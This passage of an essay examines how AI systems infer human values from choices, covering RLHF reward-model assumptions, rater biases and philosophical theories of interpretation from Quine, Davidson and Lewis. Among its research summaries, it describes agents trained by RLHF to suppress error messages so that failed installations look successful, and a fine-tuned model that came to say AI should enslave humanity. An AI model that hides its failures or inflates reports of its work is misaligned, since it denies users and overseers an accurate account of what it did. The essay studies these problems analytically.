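Even if the formula is right, comparisons reveal only differences between scores. Adding 100 points to the scores of both answers to the smoker's question doesn't change any prediction, so the scores can't show whether both answers are good or both are terrible. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that scores are comparable only between answers connected by similar comparisons. If raters compare poems with poems and recipes with recipes, their choices don't show whether a given poem is better than a given recipe.

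*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) notes that the size of the differences also depends on how noisy the learner assumes the raters are. The problem gets worse if the noise can vary from answer to answer. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proposes also asking raters whether each answer exceeds two fixed standards of quality. Under the paper's model of noise, these extra labels determine both the score and the noise.

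Knowing which of two answers a person prefers doesn't show how much the difference matters. Suppose one chatbot gives slightly nicer answers to most questions, but another is better on a medical question where an invented fact could hurt someone. The first would win more comparisons, yet people could still prefer the second overall. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no training method that uses only these choices between answers can always select the model people would prefer overall.

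A good fit wouldn't show that raters choose the way the formula describes. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the formula fits exactly whenever one process produces the winning answers and another independently produces the losing ones. For example, a developer could have a strong model write all the winners and a weak model write all the losers, and the formula would fit exactly even though nobody had compared the answers. An answer that the strong model writes eight times as often as the weak one would score log 8, or about 2.1.

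### Answers that look better than they are

Raters have limited time, and some qualities of an answer are easier to notice than others. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this by writing the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks the first answer as

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta,$$

where Δ is how much better the first answer is on careful reflection, β is how much attention the rater gives to that difference, and η is a default tendency, such as a liking for a familiar format.

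Suppose the honest answer to the smoker is better by 1 point on reflection, and the rater pays full attention, with β = 1. Suppose also that the reassuring answer is pleasant to read, which adds 2 to its log-odds. The log-odds then favor the reassuring answer by 2 − 1 = 1, so the rater picks it 73 percent of the time. The reward model scores it 1 point higher than the honest answer, and reinforcement learning makes the chatbot more reassuring. Xing shows that a default like this, which adds a fixed amount to each answer, fits the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so more comparisons won't reveal it.

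Xing also proves a result closely related to the no-free-lunch theorem. For any choice percentages strictly between 0 and 100, any scores and any levels of attention, some set of defaults makes those scores produce those percentages. The attention and the defaults together correspond to the planner, and if they are free to vary, raters' choices are compatible with every possible reward.

Uneven attention can distort the scores even when there are no defaults and most raters get every comparison right. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0 points. C might contain an error that is obvious next to B but easy to miss next to A. With one set of attention levels, the raters choose as follows.

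| Comparison | Real difference | How often the better answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 60% |
| A against C | 2 | 60% |
| B against C | 1 | 88% |

No set of scores fits these percentages. If A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C 88 percent of the time, the formula requires A to beat C 92 percent of the time. The closest fit gives A about 0.98 points, B about 1.11 and C 0, so a chatbot trained on these scores would choose B over A, the best answer.

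Xing looked for such inconsistencies in votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models. After removing ties and rarely compared pairs, 15,001 votes on 32 models remained. These inconsistencies made up 4.2 percent of the variation in the votes, while chance alone would produce 2.5 percent on average. The excess is statistically significant but small. A single score per model describes the votes almost as well as any description could, losing 0.0034 bits of information per vote. Xing cautions that mixing different people and questions could also cause the excess. The close fit is weak evidence about the more worrying case, since a taste for reassurance causes no inconsistency.

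### Raters who judge decisions instead of results

Before RLHF became common for chatbots, researchers used it to train agents in games and simulations. Raters watch two short clips of an agent and choose the one they prefer. The usual model of these choices adds up the reward in each clip and applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the totals. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people instead judge clips by regret, meaning how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best ones available.

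For example, suppose every step costs an agent 1 point until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps toward the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. But when the agent walks away, it wastes two steps and needs two more to undo them, so the regret for that clip is 4, while the regret for the other is 0. The regret model predicts that 98 percent of raters will choose the clip where the agent approaches the goal.

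To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people a game about driving a delivery van. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and driving on the roads cost smaller amounts. After excluding participants who hadn't understood the game, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people. On a standard measure of prediction error, where random guessing scores 0.69, the model that adds up rewards scored 0.62 and the regret model scored 0.57. With enough data, both models led to near-optimal driving, but with small amounts of data the regret model did so more often. The researchers could check the inferred rewards because they had told participants what everything was worth, which nobody can do for a rater comparing possible replies to a smoker.

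The choice of model also affects what we could learn from unlimited data. If we add 2 points to every step, each step earns 1 point instead of costing 1. The totals of two clips of equal length rise by the same amount, so the usual model predicts the same choices as before. But the best policy is now to avoid the goal forever and keep collecting points. Raters who judge by regret would choose differently under the two rewards, and Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based choices always determine which policies are best.

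Using the wrong one of these models often does little harm in practice. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if raters judge by regret but the learner assumes they add up rewards, the "reward" it learns measures how far each action falls short of the best one. The best action in every situation scores 0 and everything else scores less, so an agent that maximizes this score still acts optimally. Errors in the learned scores can change this, because the agent may then score higher by going around in circles or finishing early. Treating the scores as rewards gave a different result from taking the highest-scoring action in only 75 of 1,080 simulated runs.

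This also suggests a better justification for how developers usually train chatbots, which is to treat each answer as a separate task and ignore the rest of the conversation. If raters scored only the immediate benefit of an answer, the chatbot would never learn to ask a question now to give better advice later. If raters judge by regret, they already take the later benefit into account, and choosing the highest-scoring answer is correct. But raters then have to know which answer will turn out best, which for the smoker's question means predicting what the smoker will do after reading each answer.

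### Raters who want different things

A company can collect comparisons from thousands of people, but it usually trains one reward model on all of them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, aid for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns from their comparisons to leave it out, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms those who need the grant.

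Suppose 20 percent of users have low incomes, and an answer that mentions the grant is 5 points better for them but 1 point worse for the other 80 percent. On average, mentioning the grant is better by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 points. If each user chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, 99 percent of the low-income users and 27 percent of the others will prefer the answer that mentions it. That answer wins only 41 percent of comparisons, so the reward model scores it 0.35 points lower than the answer that leaves the grant out.

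Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when raters differ in ways the reward model can't see, the model ranks answers by their average win rate against the alternatives, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. This is why answer B wrongly ranked above answer A. A won 60 percent of its comparisons, while B won 40 percent against A and 88 percent against C, an average of 64 percent. Like voters, raters may also gain by misreporting their preferences, so training on their comparisons assumes that they answer sincerely.

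A better method couldn't recover the average from the same clicks, because 41 percent of users would also choose the answer with the grant if everyone agreed that it was 0.35 points worse. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that with two or more types of user, no method can learn how answers rank by average reward without some information about who made each choice.

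Researchers have proposed several ways to collect more information. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider raters who split evenly between two answers. The raters may all be choosing at random, half may firmly prefer each answer, or none may have a preference but the form requires them to pick one. The paper shows that a developer can distinguish these cases by asking some raters the same question twice and letting others decline to choose.

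| Why raters split evenly | Two different raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, disagrees | Raters who would decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is choosing at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half firmly prefer each answer | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The method assumes that raters don't change between the two questions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) questions a similar assumption, because a rater's state may shift during the work and preference datasets rarely record it. Repeating a question also doesn't show whether a consistent choice expresses a value or a bias, since a rater with a lasting weakness for flattery picks the flattering answer both times.

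Echenique and colleagues propose recording how long each choice takes. In a standard psychological model, a person gathers evidence for both options until the balance reaches a threshold, which happens sooner when the options differ more in value. Low-income students, for whom the grant matters a lot, should therefore choose quickly. The researchers prove that choices and response times together reveal the average preference, even if each person is anonymous and chooses only once. But they assume that everyone has the same threshold. If some people choose quickly because their thresholds are lower, the method will overestimate the strength of their preferences and give them too much weight.

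Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest a more modest remedy, in which the reward model estimates a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged answers by helpfulness and others by whether the answers avoided assisting with harmful requests. Wide ranges showed where these aims conflicted. Marking down answers with wide ranges made the reward model much less likely to favor answers that complied with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

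One rater can also have several aims. Someone comparing two self-driving cars may find one safer and the other faster, and refuse to say which is better overall. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets raters call such options incomparable. In their model, these answers reveal the sum of the rater's objectives, but if there are three or more objectives, infinitely many ways of dividing that sum among them still fit the answers.

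### Raters who see only part of what happened

In an earlier example, a doctor acted on something that the learner couldn't see in the medical record. RLHF can have the opposite problem, where the rater knows less than the machine. Leon Lang and colleagues studied this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). In one of their examples, an agent installs software and the rater sees only a log of its work.

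Suppose half of all installations succeed, and success is worth 10 points to the user. If the log contains an error message, the rater knows that the installation failed and gives it 0. If the log is clean, the rater is 90 percent sure that it succeeded and gives it 9. An agent that reports errors averages 4.5 points. An agent that suppresses error messages gets 9 every time, although half of its installations still fail. RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide its failures, even if every rater is sincere and values only working software.

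When raters see only part of what an agent does, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can train the agent to make its work look better than it is, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. It can also train the agent to impress raters with effort the user would rather it spent elsewhere, which they call overjustification. They prove that, under their assumptions, whenever incomplete observation leads RLHF to a policy worse than the best one, that policy has at least one of these faults. If the learner has an accurate model of what raters saw and how they guess at the rest, it can correct for what they missed, sometimes completely. In other cases, different reward functions still fit the same choices.

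### Building in a theory of bias

Other researchers have replaced the Bradley-Terry formula with one that takes human biases into account. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and that a loss usually feels worse than an equal gain feels good. In 2024 Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues based a training method on this, which they named Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO). Raters label single answers as good or bad, and training maximizes

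$$\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(u - z)\big) \text{ for good answers}, \qquad \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z - u)\big) \text{ for bad ones.}$$

Here u measures how much more likely the chatbot has become to give the answer since this training began, and z is a reference point based on the average change. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how heavily good and bad answers count, respectively. In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO did as well as or better than methods that need comparisons.

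KTO trains the chatbot to maximize value as people perceive it, including their stronger reaction to losses, so these results don't show that it finds what people value underneath their biases. Evans and colleagues, by contrast, modeled impatience so that they could infer what the person preferred apart from it. An economist who thought the stronger reaction to losses was a mistake would want a formula that doesn't try to satisfy it. Developers also use KTO's two weights to compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad examples, so the method's success is only weak evidence about human psychology.

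### Do language models already share human assumptions?

Armstrong and Mindermann inferred from their theorem that people share normative assumptions that they didn't learn by observing behavior. A language model might get these assumptions from human writing. Novels, biographies, advice columns and court judgments are full of claims about what someone wanted and where they went wrong, and a model must predict these claims to predict the texts well. If we describe a smoker who buys a packet every day and regrets it, a current chatbot will talk about addiction rather than suggest that the smoker hates cigarettes and always does the opposite of what they want.

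A developer could tell the model to judge the smoker's behavior as a well-informed friend would, and rely on its knowledge of people for the rest. This is the most promising answer so far to Armstrong's fear that a programmer would have to write out the right assumptions one by one. Practical evidence indicates that models' knowledge of people is good enough for this. Wu describes a method in which a language model replaces the human raters, and reports research that found the results comparable to those of RLHF. The method could hardly work that well if models were bad at predicting which answers people prefer.

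Agreement with people is a limited test, however, because a model can also learn their mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists some common ones, such as choosing an answer because it is longer or because it is fluent, even though it is wrong. A model that reproduced these mistakes would agree with human raters more often than one that avoided them.

A bigger problem is that a model can predict a judgment without acting on it, just as con artists may understand their victims' wishes perfectly and still act against them. A model trained only on text can continue a tobacco advertisement as convincingly as a leaflet about quitting, and later training determines which of the two its advice resembles. If that training uses the clicks from the smoker example, the chatbot may be able to explain why the honest answer would serve the smoker better and still give the reassuring one because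 that answer scored one point higher.

The theorem also still applies, because what people say about one another's mistakes is part of their behavior. A model can learn from text that most people would call the daily cigarette a mistake, but the claim that a helper should therefore treat it as one is a normative assumption. This assumption is short and excludes the perverse explanations along with many others, so language models may have made the missing assumptions much easier to state, though they are still necessary.

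Someone also has to decide whose judgments count. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that raters' judgments vary with culture, expertise, fatigue and the instructions they receive, and that some tasks may have no single correct preference. Human writing varies at least as much. For example, a 1950s advertisement presents smoking as one of life's pleasures, while a doctor writing today calls it an addiction. A model can predict both views, but a chatbot that advises a smoker has to favor one. Having it follow whichever view is more common in its training data assumes that the people who wrote the most were right.

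### Putting the assumptions in writing

Some developers now publish documents describing how their models should behave. In 2022 the AI company Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which a language model compares answers using a list of written principles, and its comparisons replace some of those made by people. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 is much longer and includes the reasons for its guidance. Under OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, models should consider the intention behind a request as well as its literal wording.

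These documents contain normative assumptions of the kind the theorem calls for. For instance, Anthropic's constitution says that it is acceptable for people to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. Applied to smoking, this test would favor the smoker's wish to quit over today's craving, provided the smoker would stand by that wish after thinking it over. No record of purchases could show that this is the right test. The Bradley-Terry formula makes an equally strong assumption, that whatever raters tend to click on is better. People can read the constitution's test and object to it, but few users will ever see the formula.

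A written assumption still needs interpretation. The phrase "on reflection" leaves open how long the smoker should reflect, what they should know, and whether they should reflect before or after a cigarette. The model has to fill these gaps with what it learned from human writing, so its designers still rely on judgments that nobody wrote down.

Developers also have to train the model to follow the document, and training examples can fit more than one aim. For example, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which it answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. The resulting model also gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity. It gave alarming answers about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions. Training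 on the same flawed code didn't have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

The code could have come from an assistant that wanted to harm its users or from one that was helping a teacher, and the wording of the requests determined which one the model came to resemble. Training a chatbot on honest answers to smokers creates a similar ambiguity. The answers could come from a chatbot that cares about the smoker's health or from one that disapproves of smoking, and the difference might appear only when someone who has thought it over says they want to keep smoking.

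## Is there a fact about what a person values for the assumptions to get right?

An assumption about what a person values can be mistaken only if there is a fact about what that person values. Nobody knows how many leaves a particular oak had in the summer of 1800, but it had some number, so any guess is right or wrong. Philosophers say that the evidence underdetermines the number, meaning that there is a fact but the evidence doesn't reveal it. They would call Hamlet's blood type indeterminate, because Shakespeare never gave him one and so there is no fact to discover. A film director who needs a blood type for Hamlet can make a suitable choice but not a correct one.

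This difference affects how a helper should reason about the smoker from the first section. The smoker loses 7 points by smoking every day if they value quitting, and 11 points by never smoking if they value smoking. If there is a fact about which they value, the helper can estimate the probability q that it is quitting. Supplying cigarettes loses 7q points on average and getting the person to quit loses 11(1 − q), so the helper should favor quitting once q passes 11/18, or about 61 percent. In this case, a helper who is confident and wrong does harm even if nobody ever finds out. If there is no such fact, q isn't the probability of anything. The craving and the regret are both real, but someone has to choose how much weight to give each. That choice can suit a purpose well or badly, but no discovery could show that it was false.

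Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is compatible with either view. It shows that there is no fact only if values consist in nothing beyond behavior. Arguments about the goals of machines also fall short of showing that there is no fact. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how strong a want must be to count as wanting cheese, and whether wanting cheese tomorrow counts. They think the answers are negotiable, which suggests indeterminacy. But they also say that a failure to measure goals may only show that the model is inadequate, in which case there could still be a fact.

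### A word for rabbits

The American philosopher W. V. Quine gave the best-known argument for indeterminacy in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist among people whose language is unrelated to any other. They say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" also fits, since the two always appear together. The linguist could point to an ear, then a foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai. A yes would favor "rabbit" if the phrase the linguist uses for "the same" does mean that. But if it means "part of the same animal as", the answer would be yes for rabbit parts too. A second odd translation can keep the first consistent with what people say, just as an odd planner can keep an odd reward function consistent with what a person does.

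Quine thought that conflicting translations could each fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no fact would make one of them the correct one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* extends this conclusion to beliefs, holding that no account of them can ever be uniquely correct. Quine distinguished this from ordinary scientific uncertainty. Two theories of physics might fit every observation and one of them could still be true, but he held that even the whole truth about physics would not determine which translation is correct.

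Quine supplements the evidence from behavior with practical advice, such as to avoid translations that make people believe obvious absurdities. If we apply similar advice to the diner who always takes cake, we will reject the explanation that they hate it and always choose what they like least, and the explanation that they value nothing and eat from habit. On Quine's view, we would reject these explanations because they are awkward to work with, and we couldn't say that they were false.

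### Making sense of a whole person

Davidson widened the linguist's task to include beliefs and desires, because what people say depends on these as well as on what their words mean. To make this possible, the interpreter follows a principle of charity, looking for an account on which the person is consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", by the interpreter's own standards.

Lillehammer's *Davidson on Value and Objectivity* separates two demands within this principle. Coherence requires that a person's beliefs mostly agree with one another and that their actions mostly serve their desires. Correspondence requires that the person mostly respond to the same features of the world as the interpreter, for example by believing that it is raining when it rains. Davidson applied correspondence to desires as well as beliefs.

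Coherence excludes the diner who hates cake and always takes it, because their desires never give them a reason for what they do. It also excludes the diner who values nothing, because they have no reasons at all. It doesn't exclude a diner who wants to perform each of their actions for its own sake. Correspondence counts against that interpretation, because an interpreter would expect the diner to want something recognizably desirable about cake, such as its taste.

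Charity still allows people to act against their better judgment. As Marcia Cavell explains in her introduction to Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Davidson thought the mind contains partly separate groups of beliefs and desires, so a desire in one group can cause an action that the person judges, all things considered, to be a mistake. A craving could make the smoker buy cigarettes in this way. But we can only describe someone like this if most of what they think and do makes sense, so Davidson's account allows for a reluctant smoker but not for a person who gets everything backward.

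Davidson accepted some indeterminacy but thought it harmless. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, cite his comparison with the Fahrenheit and centigrade scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature. They note that critics doubt whether all the indeterminacy in his theory is so superficial. The comparison suits reward functions that differ only in their units, but not the two accounts of the smoker, which call for opposite kinds of help.

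### The physical facts about Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagined an interpreter who has every physical fact about a stranger named Karl. He asked "how do the facts determine these facts?", meaning how the physical facts determine what Karl wants, rather than how anyone could find out. He assumed that two physically identical Karls couldn't differ in their desires, and that any question the physical facts left open would have no answer.

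Lewis linked the physical facts to Karl's desires through what he called our general theory of persons, a mass of commonplaces about how people's beliefs, desires and actions normally fit together. He thought this theory defines its own terms, so a system of states counts as Karl's beliefs and desires only if it more or less conforms to the theory. On his view, an interpreter who assumes that Karl's desires tend to produce actions that serve them is relying on part of what "desire" means, rather than making a guess about Karl that might turn out to be wrong.

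Lewis listed six principles, most of them about language. The two that matter most here are the rationalization principle and the principle of charity. The rationalization principle requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. In Lewis's more exact version, Karl's action must have the highest expected utility of those open to him, or tie for the highest. This excludes the diner who hates cake. The diner who values nothing satisfies the exact version, because every action ties at zero, but a tie is not a good reason to take cake. The principle of charity excludes this diner more clearly, because it requires that Karl desire what he ought to desire.

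In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis showed that assuming a person is rational doesn't, by itself, rule out enough interpretations of what they value. His proof compares possible worlds that are alike in everything the person will ever observe or do. Suppose a woman gives money to a charity abroad and will never learn what it did. We can interpret her in two ways.

| | Kind donor | Cruel donor |
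|---|---|---|
| Probability that the money feeds people | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability that it harms them | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Value of feeding them | +10 | −10 |
| Value of harming them | −10 | +10 |
| Expected value of giving | 8 | 8 |

Both donors are perfectly rational and both give. The cruel donor's strange beliefs offset her strange values. The rule that people tend to choose what they want excludes the diner who hates cake, but it doesn't distinguish between these donors.

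Lewis's remedy was to limit what people can believe and want. An interpreter should assume that people learn from evidence in sensible ways, have recognizable basic values, and think in terms of what he called natural properties, which mark real similarities between things. For example, someone born on a Tuesday would act the same way whether they wanted a long life, or wanted a long life unless they were born on a Monday, and in that case a life lasting an even number of weeks. We should interpret them as having the first desire.

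This resembles the preference for simple explanations, but Lewis thought that fitting an interpretation with natural contents is part of what it is to have a belief or desire. He denied that people just happen to think in natural terms, or that interpreters should presume without evidence that they do. Naturalness counts against an account on which a person wants each of their actions for its own sake, because most people's actions form a long list with little in common. It doesn't help determine whether a person wants something or wants to avoid it, since wanting cake and wanting to avoid cake are about equally natural.

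### Desires as causes

Lewis was a realist about desires and thought of them as inner states that cause behavior. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* explains that Lewis compared the contents of these states to the numbers on a temperature scale. We label a state according to its place in a network of causes. If one state normally leads to more coffee-seeking than another, we should, other things being equal, describe it as a stronger desire for coffee.

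This gives a realist an answer to the problem of labeling brain circuits described earlier. If a stronger signal in some circuit normally makes people take the cake, then "displeasure at cake" is the wrong label for that signal, because we call states with that effect desires. But the smoker's craving and resolve both have effects, and this rule doesn't show which expresses what the person values. Elliott adds that Lewis often treated a person's whole system of beliefs and desires as the basic unit, because we have few common-sense beliefs about how it divides into parts. A learner that needs a separate reward function may therefore depend on a division that the ordinary concept of desire doesn't provide.

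The word "normally" also allows one person to be an exception. Lewis illustrated this in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) with a mass-produced calculator. In the Texas Instruments 58C, a certain hardware state means that register 17 holds the number 6099241494. In a calculator made with a defect, the state may not have its usual effects, but it still means that the register holds that number, because that is its role in 58Cs generally. In Lewis's view, what a person's state means likewise depends on its usual role in the person's kind.

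On this view, a diner could hate cake and still always take it. Their brain would be in the state that makes other people avoid cake, but a defect would make them take it. Studying this diner's behavior would never reveal the hatred, though comparing their brain with other people's might. So there is a fact about what the diner values, but their behavior alone isn't enough to determine it. Such people must be rare, because if everyone in that state took the cake, it wouldn't be a state of hating cake.

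Another realist proposal, from Williams's *Affect, desire and interpretation*, is that the facts that determine what a person desires include whether an experience feels good or bad to them. Williams includes feelings to explain how we can compare the strength of different people's desires. Feelings could also settle whether a desire is positive or negative. If eating cake feels good to the diner, that counts against saying they hate it. Feelings are less help with the smoker, because in the first section's table a cigarette gives 2 points of pleasure whether the person values smoking or quitting.

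Lewis expected a few cases to have no answer, because sometimes no interpretation satisfies every principle and several are equally good compromises. His example was a compulsive thief with confused desires. The smoker could be another, since "wants to smoke" fits what they do and "wants to quit" fits what they say, but neither fits both perfectly.

He refused to accept that two different interpretations could both satisfy the principles perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he wrote, they would have proved "that we have not yet found all the constraints". He would presumably have said the same about Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. But he called this a credo, and he stated it without arguing that the missing constraints exist.

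Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think this confidence is misplaced. They consider Karla, whose preferences satisfy all the axioms of a standard decision theory. Karla thinks it more likely that it will snow in Copenhagen in December and she will have a successful career than that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career. They show that another combination of beliefs and desires fits all her preferences equally well but reverses this order. If Karla's beliefs are definite, her preferences and the theory don't determine them. Elliott considers it a myth that Lewis's theory rests on such results, because Lewis relied on further principles to break ties. A value learner would need those principles in full, but Elliott grants that Lewis only sketched them.

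### Interpreting in order to predict and in order to help

Daniel Dennett treated interpretation as a way of making predictions. To take what he called the intentional stance toward something, we assume it is a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. This works well for predicting a Go program's moves, but physics is better for predicting how planets move.

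Anyone who takes the intentional stance assumes that people are rational, and successful prediction justifies the assumption. This rules out a diner who hates cake, because the interpreter has already assumed that the diner pursues what they want. Someone who explains the lunches by habit abandons the stance and treats the diner as a mechanism. But an interpreter who assumed that people always pursue the opposite of what they want, and reversed every want to match, would predict the same lunches. Dennett thought the patterns we see by taking the stance are real, but he didn't believe that any deeper fact could decide between two interpretations that predict equally well.

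Armstrong's view in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* is similar, but the purpose of his preference stance is to find out what people want so that we can satisfy it. He says that a person's preferences are "not a fact about the world" but an interpretation that we choose for some purpose. He imagines a superintelligent AI that can predict people perfectly and concludes that they are fully rational, and he writes that it "would not be wrong."

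Armstrong also explains why preferences seem like facts. Evolution gave people an ability to understand others by imagining themselves in their place, and we all use it in much the same way. It also helps us predict what others will do, probably because our goals and our means of predicting behavior evolved together. To Armstrong, this is a fact about the interpreters. People who applied the same ability to the weather found an angry Thor an easier explanation of lightning than electromagnetism, though Thor is a far more complex explanation for anything without a human mind.

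The reader whose comment prompted the essay answered with another comparison to temperature. Temperature scales can run in either direction. Anders Celsius's original scale of 1742 ran backward, with water boiling at 0 and freezing at 100, so a heating system built to maximize the number on that scale would freeze the house. But some things really are hotter than others, whichever scale we use. In the same way, the reader argued, that many mathematical models can be made of a person's preferences doesn't show that the preferences are subjective.

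Armstrong replied that a generic outside observer wouldn't see any specific set of preferences in us. He thought it was enough that people have preferences in a subjective sense, which they can define using empathy and reflection. The reader asked whether an observer who fully understood human feelings would also fail to see specific preferences, since there is an objective sense in which a person likes things.

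The reader seems right about the sign. If "the diner hates cake" only means that someone has recorded the diner's liking for cake on a reversed scale, it is true but harmless, provided the helper knows to minimize the number. If it means that the diner would be better served by salad, it is a different claim about the diner, and Lewis could call it false. Armstrong's theorem shows that behavior and simplicity don't rule that claim out, though the meaning of "hate" still might. But Armstrong is right that a machine could predict everything we do without our concept of desire. Lewis would have to agree that someone must give the machine that concept, though he would say that the machine could then apply it correctly or incorrectly.

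### Whose values does charity use?

Interpreters can rule out that the diner hates cake without assuming that the diner shares their values. This use of charity therefore avoids the most obvious worry about it, which is that interpreters will find their own values in everyone they interpret. An interpreter who can't stand cake can still conclude from a hundred lunches that the diner likes it. The rule that people tend to pursue what they want applies whatever they want, so interpreters with different tastes will reach the same conclusion.

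Interpreters who strictly applied only that rule would treat every choice as a preference and never find a mistake. They also couldn't rule out the account on which the donor is cruel. To do that, they need limits on what people can want, and Lewis admitted that he drew those limits from our own desires. He held that Karl ought to desire what we desire, or what we would have desired in his place. He answered the objection that this is only our opinion with "Yes. Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" On the crudest version of this principle, interpreters who themselves wished to harm strangers would choose the cruel account of the donor.

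Lewis preferred a version that allows for differences between people. In this version, we consider whether some shared set of basic values, combined with Karl's beliefs, would produce roughly the desires we attribute to him. Karl may have learned to like raw eel even if we haven't. This keeps interpreters from treating every unfamiliar taste as a mistake, but it doesn't make them agree. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that three charitable people with different desires and evidence will interpret the same person in three different ways. A doctor who has treated lung disease and a contented smoker could both follow Lewis's principle carefully and still disagree about what the smoker in our example values.

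Davidson didn't think that relying on the interpreter's values made interpretation subjective. According to Cavell, he argued that it would be subjective only if we had some other idea of what beliefs and desires are really like, and that we don't. Lillehammer accepts Davidson's theory of the mind for the sake of argument but still finds that it supports agreement only on a limited core of basic values. Davidson expected disagreement about fairness, justice and social welfare, which are far from that core. The smoker's trade-off between pleasure and health seems to lie outside it too. Charity can establish that the smoker cares about both, since nearly everyone does, but not how much weight the smoker gives each.

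When the best interpretations of a person conflict, Lewis suggested attributing to them only the attitudes on which those interpretations agree. This would sometimes be enough for a helper. The imaginary filter from earlier, which spares smokers the ill effects half the time, is an improvement on either account of the smoker. It reduces the discounted harm of a cigarette to 0.45 points if the person values smoking and to 1.35 if they value quitting. Since a cigarette brings 2 points of pleasure, both accounts imply that smoking with a free filter is better than abstaining. Without the filter, the accounts conflict over whether the helper should bring cigarettes or nicotine patches, and the attitudes they share don't settle it.

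## Does telling a mistake from a preference require a value judgment?

A helper deciding whether to bring a smoker cigarettes or nicotine patches has to treat either the smoker's purchases or the smoker's regrets as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions behind such choices normative. They describe their theorem as an instance of a problem that the philosopher David Hume raised. Hume argued that, without a further assumption, no statement about what is the case implies anything about what ought to be. In their comparison, a person's behavior is the "is" and the person's reward function is the "ought".

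### Where an "ought" comes in

Taken literally, the comparison doesn't work, because "the smoker values quitting" describes the smoker. A tobacco company could find out that it is true and design a campaign to keep the smoker buying, without anyone at the company needing an opinion on whether the smoker ought to quit. If Lewis was right that desires are inner states that cause behavior, the statement is as factual as one about the smoker's blood pressure.

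To infer a smoker's values from their purchases, we need a premise about how the smoker decides, for example that they count tomorrow's harm half as much as today's. That premise sounds like a psychological claim, whereas getting from "smoking causes cancer" to "you ought to stop smoking" requires a premise that contains an "ought", such as that people ought to protect their health.

But this premise isn't enough, because we also have to treat the impatience as a fault in planning and not as part of what the smoker wants, as with the two smokers in the first section. A fault is a departure from how someone should plan, so calling the impatience a fault may involve an "ought", but it needn't be ours. If the smoker has a standard for planning and falls short of it, we can report that without endorsing the standard, just as we can report that a chess player broke the rules.

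Another "ought" comes from what the learner does with its conclusion. Unlike the tobacco company, which uses the smoker's values as information, a value learner uses them as instructions, because its designers decided that it should give people what they value. No fact about the smoker implies that it should. After that decision, any choice about how to describe the smoker is also a choice about how to treat the smoker. If Armstrong is right that preferences are an interpretation, both choices have to be made together, because there is no independent fact about the smoker's preferences to describe.

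### Three senses of "substantive"

People who call an assumption substantive may mean any of three things:

- Behavior can't count for or against it.
- Replacing it would change what the learner does, given the same data.
- It ranks some outcomes as better than others.

An assumption can have one of these features without the others. If a helper thinks the pharmacy closes at six when it closes at five, it will arrive too late to buy the patches. That belief affects the outcome, but anyone can check it, and it isn't about what is good for the smoker. The convention that electrons are negative can't be checked, but it makes no difference to what anyone builds.

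Three assumptions that a value learner might make about the smoker compare as follows.

| Assumption | Can behavior count against it? | Does it affect what the helper brings? | Does it rank outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are Boltzmann-rational | in part | yes | not by itself |
| Stated regret is accurate | no | yes | not unless regrets conflict |
| Calm choices outrank impulsive ones | no, unless "outrank" means "are better informed" | yes | yes, with the same exception |

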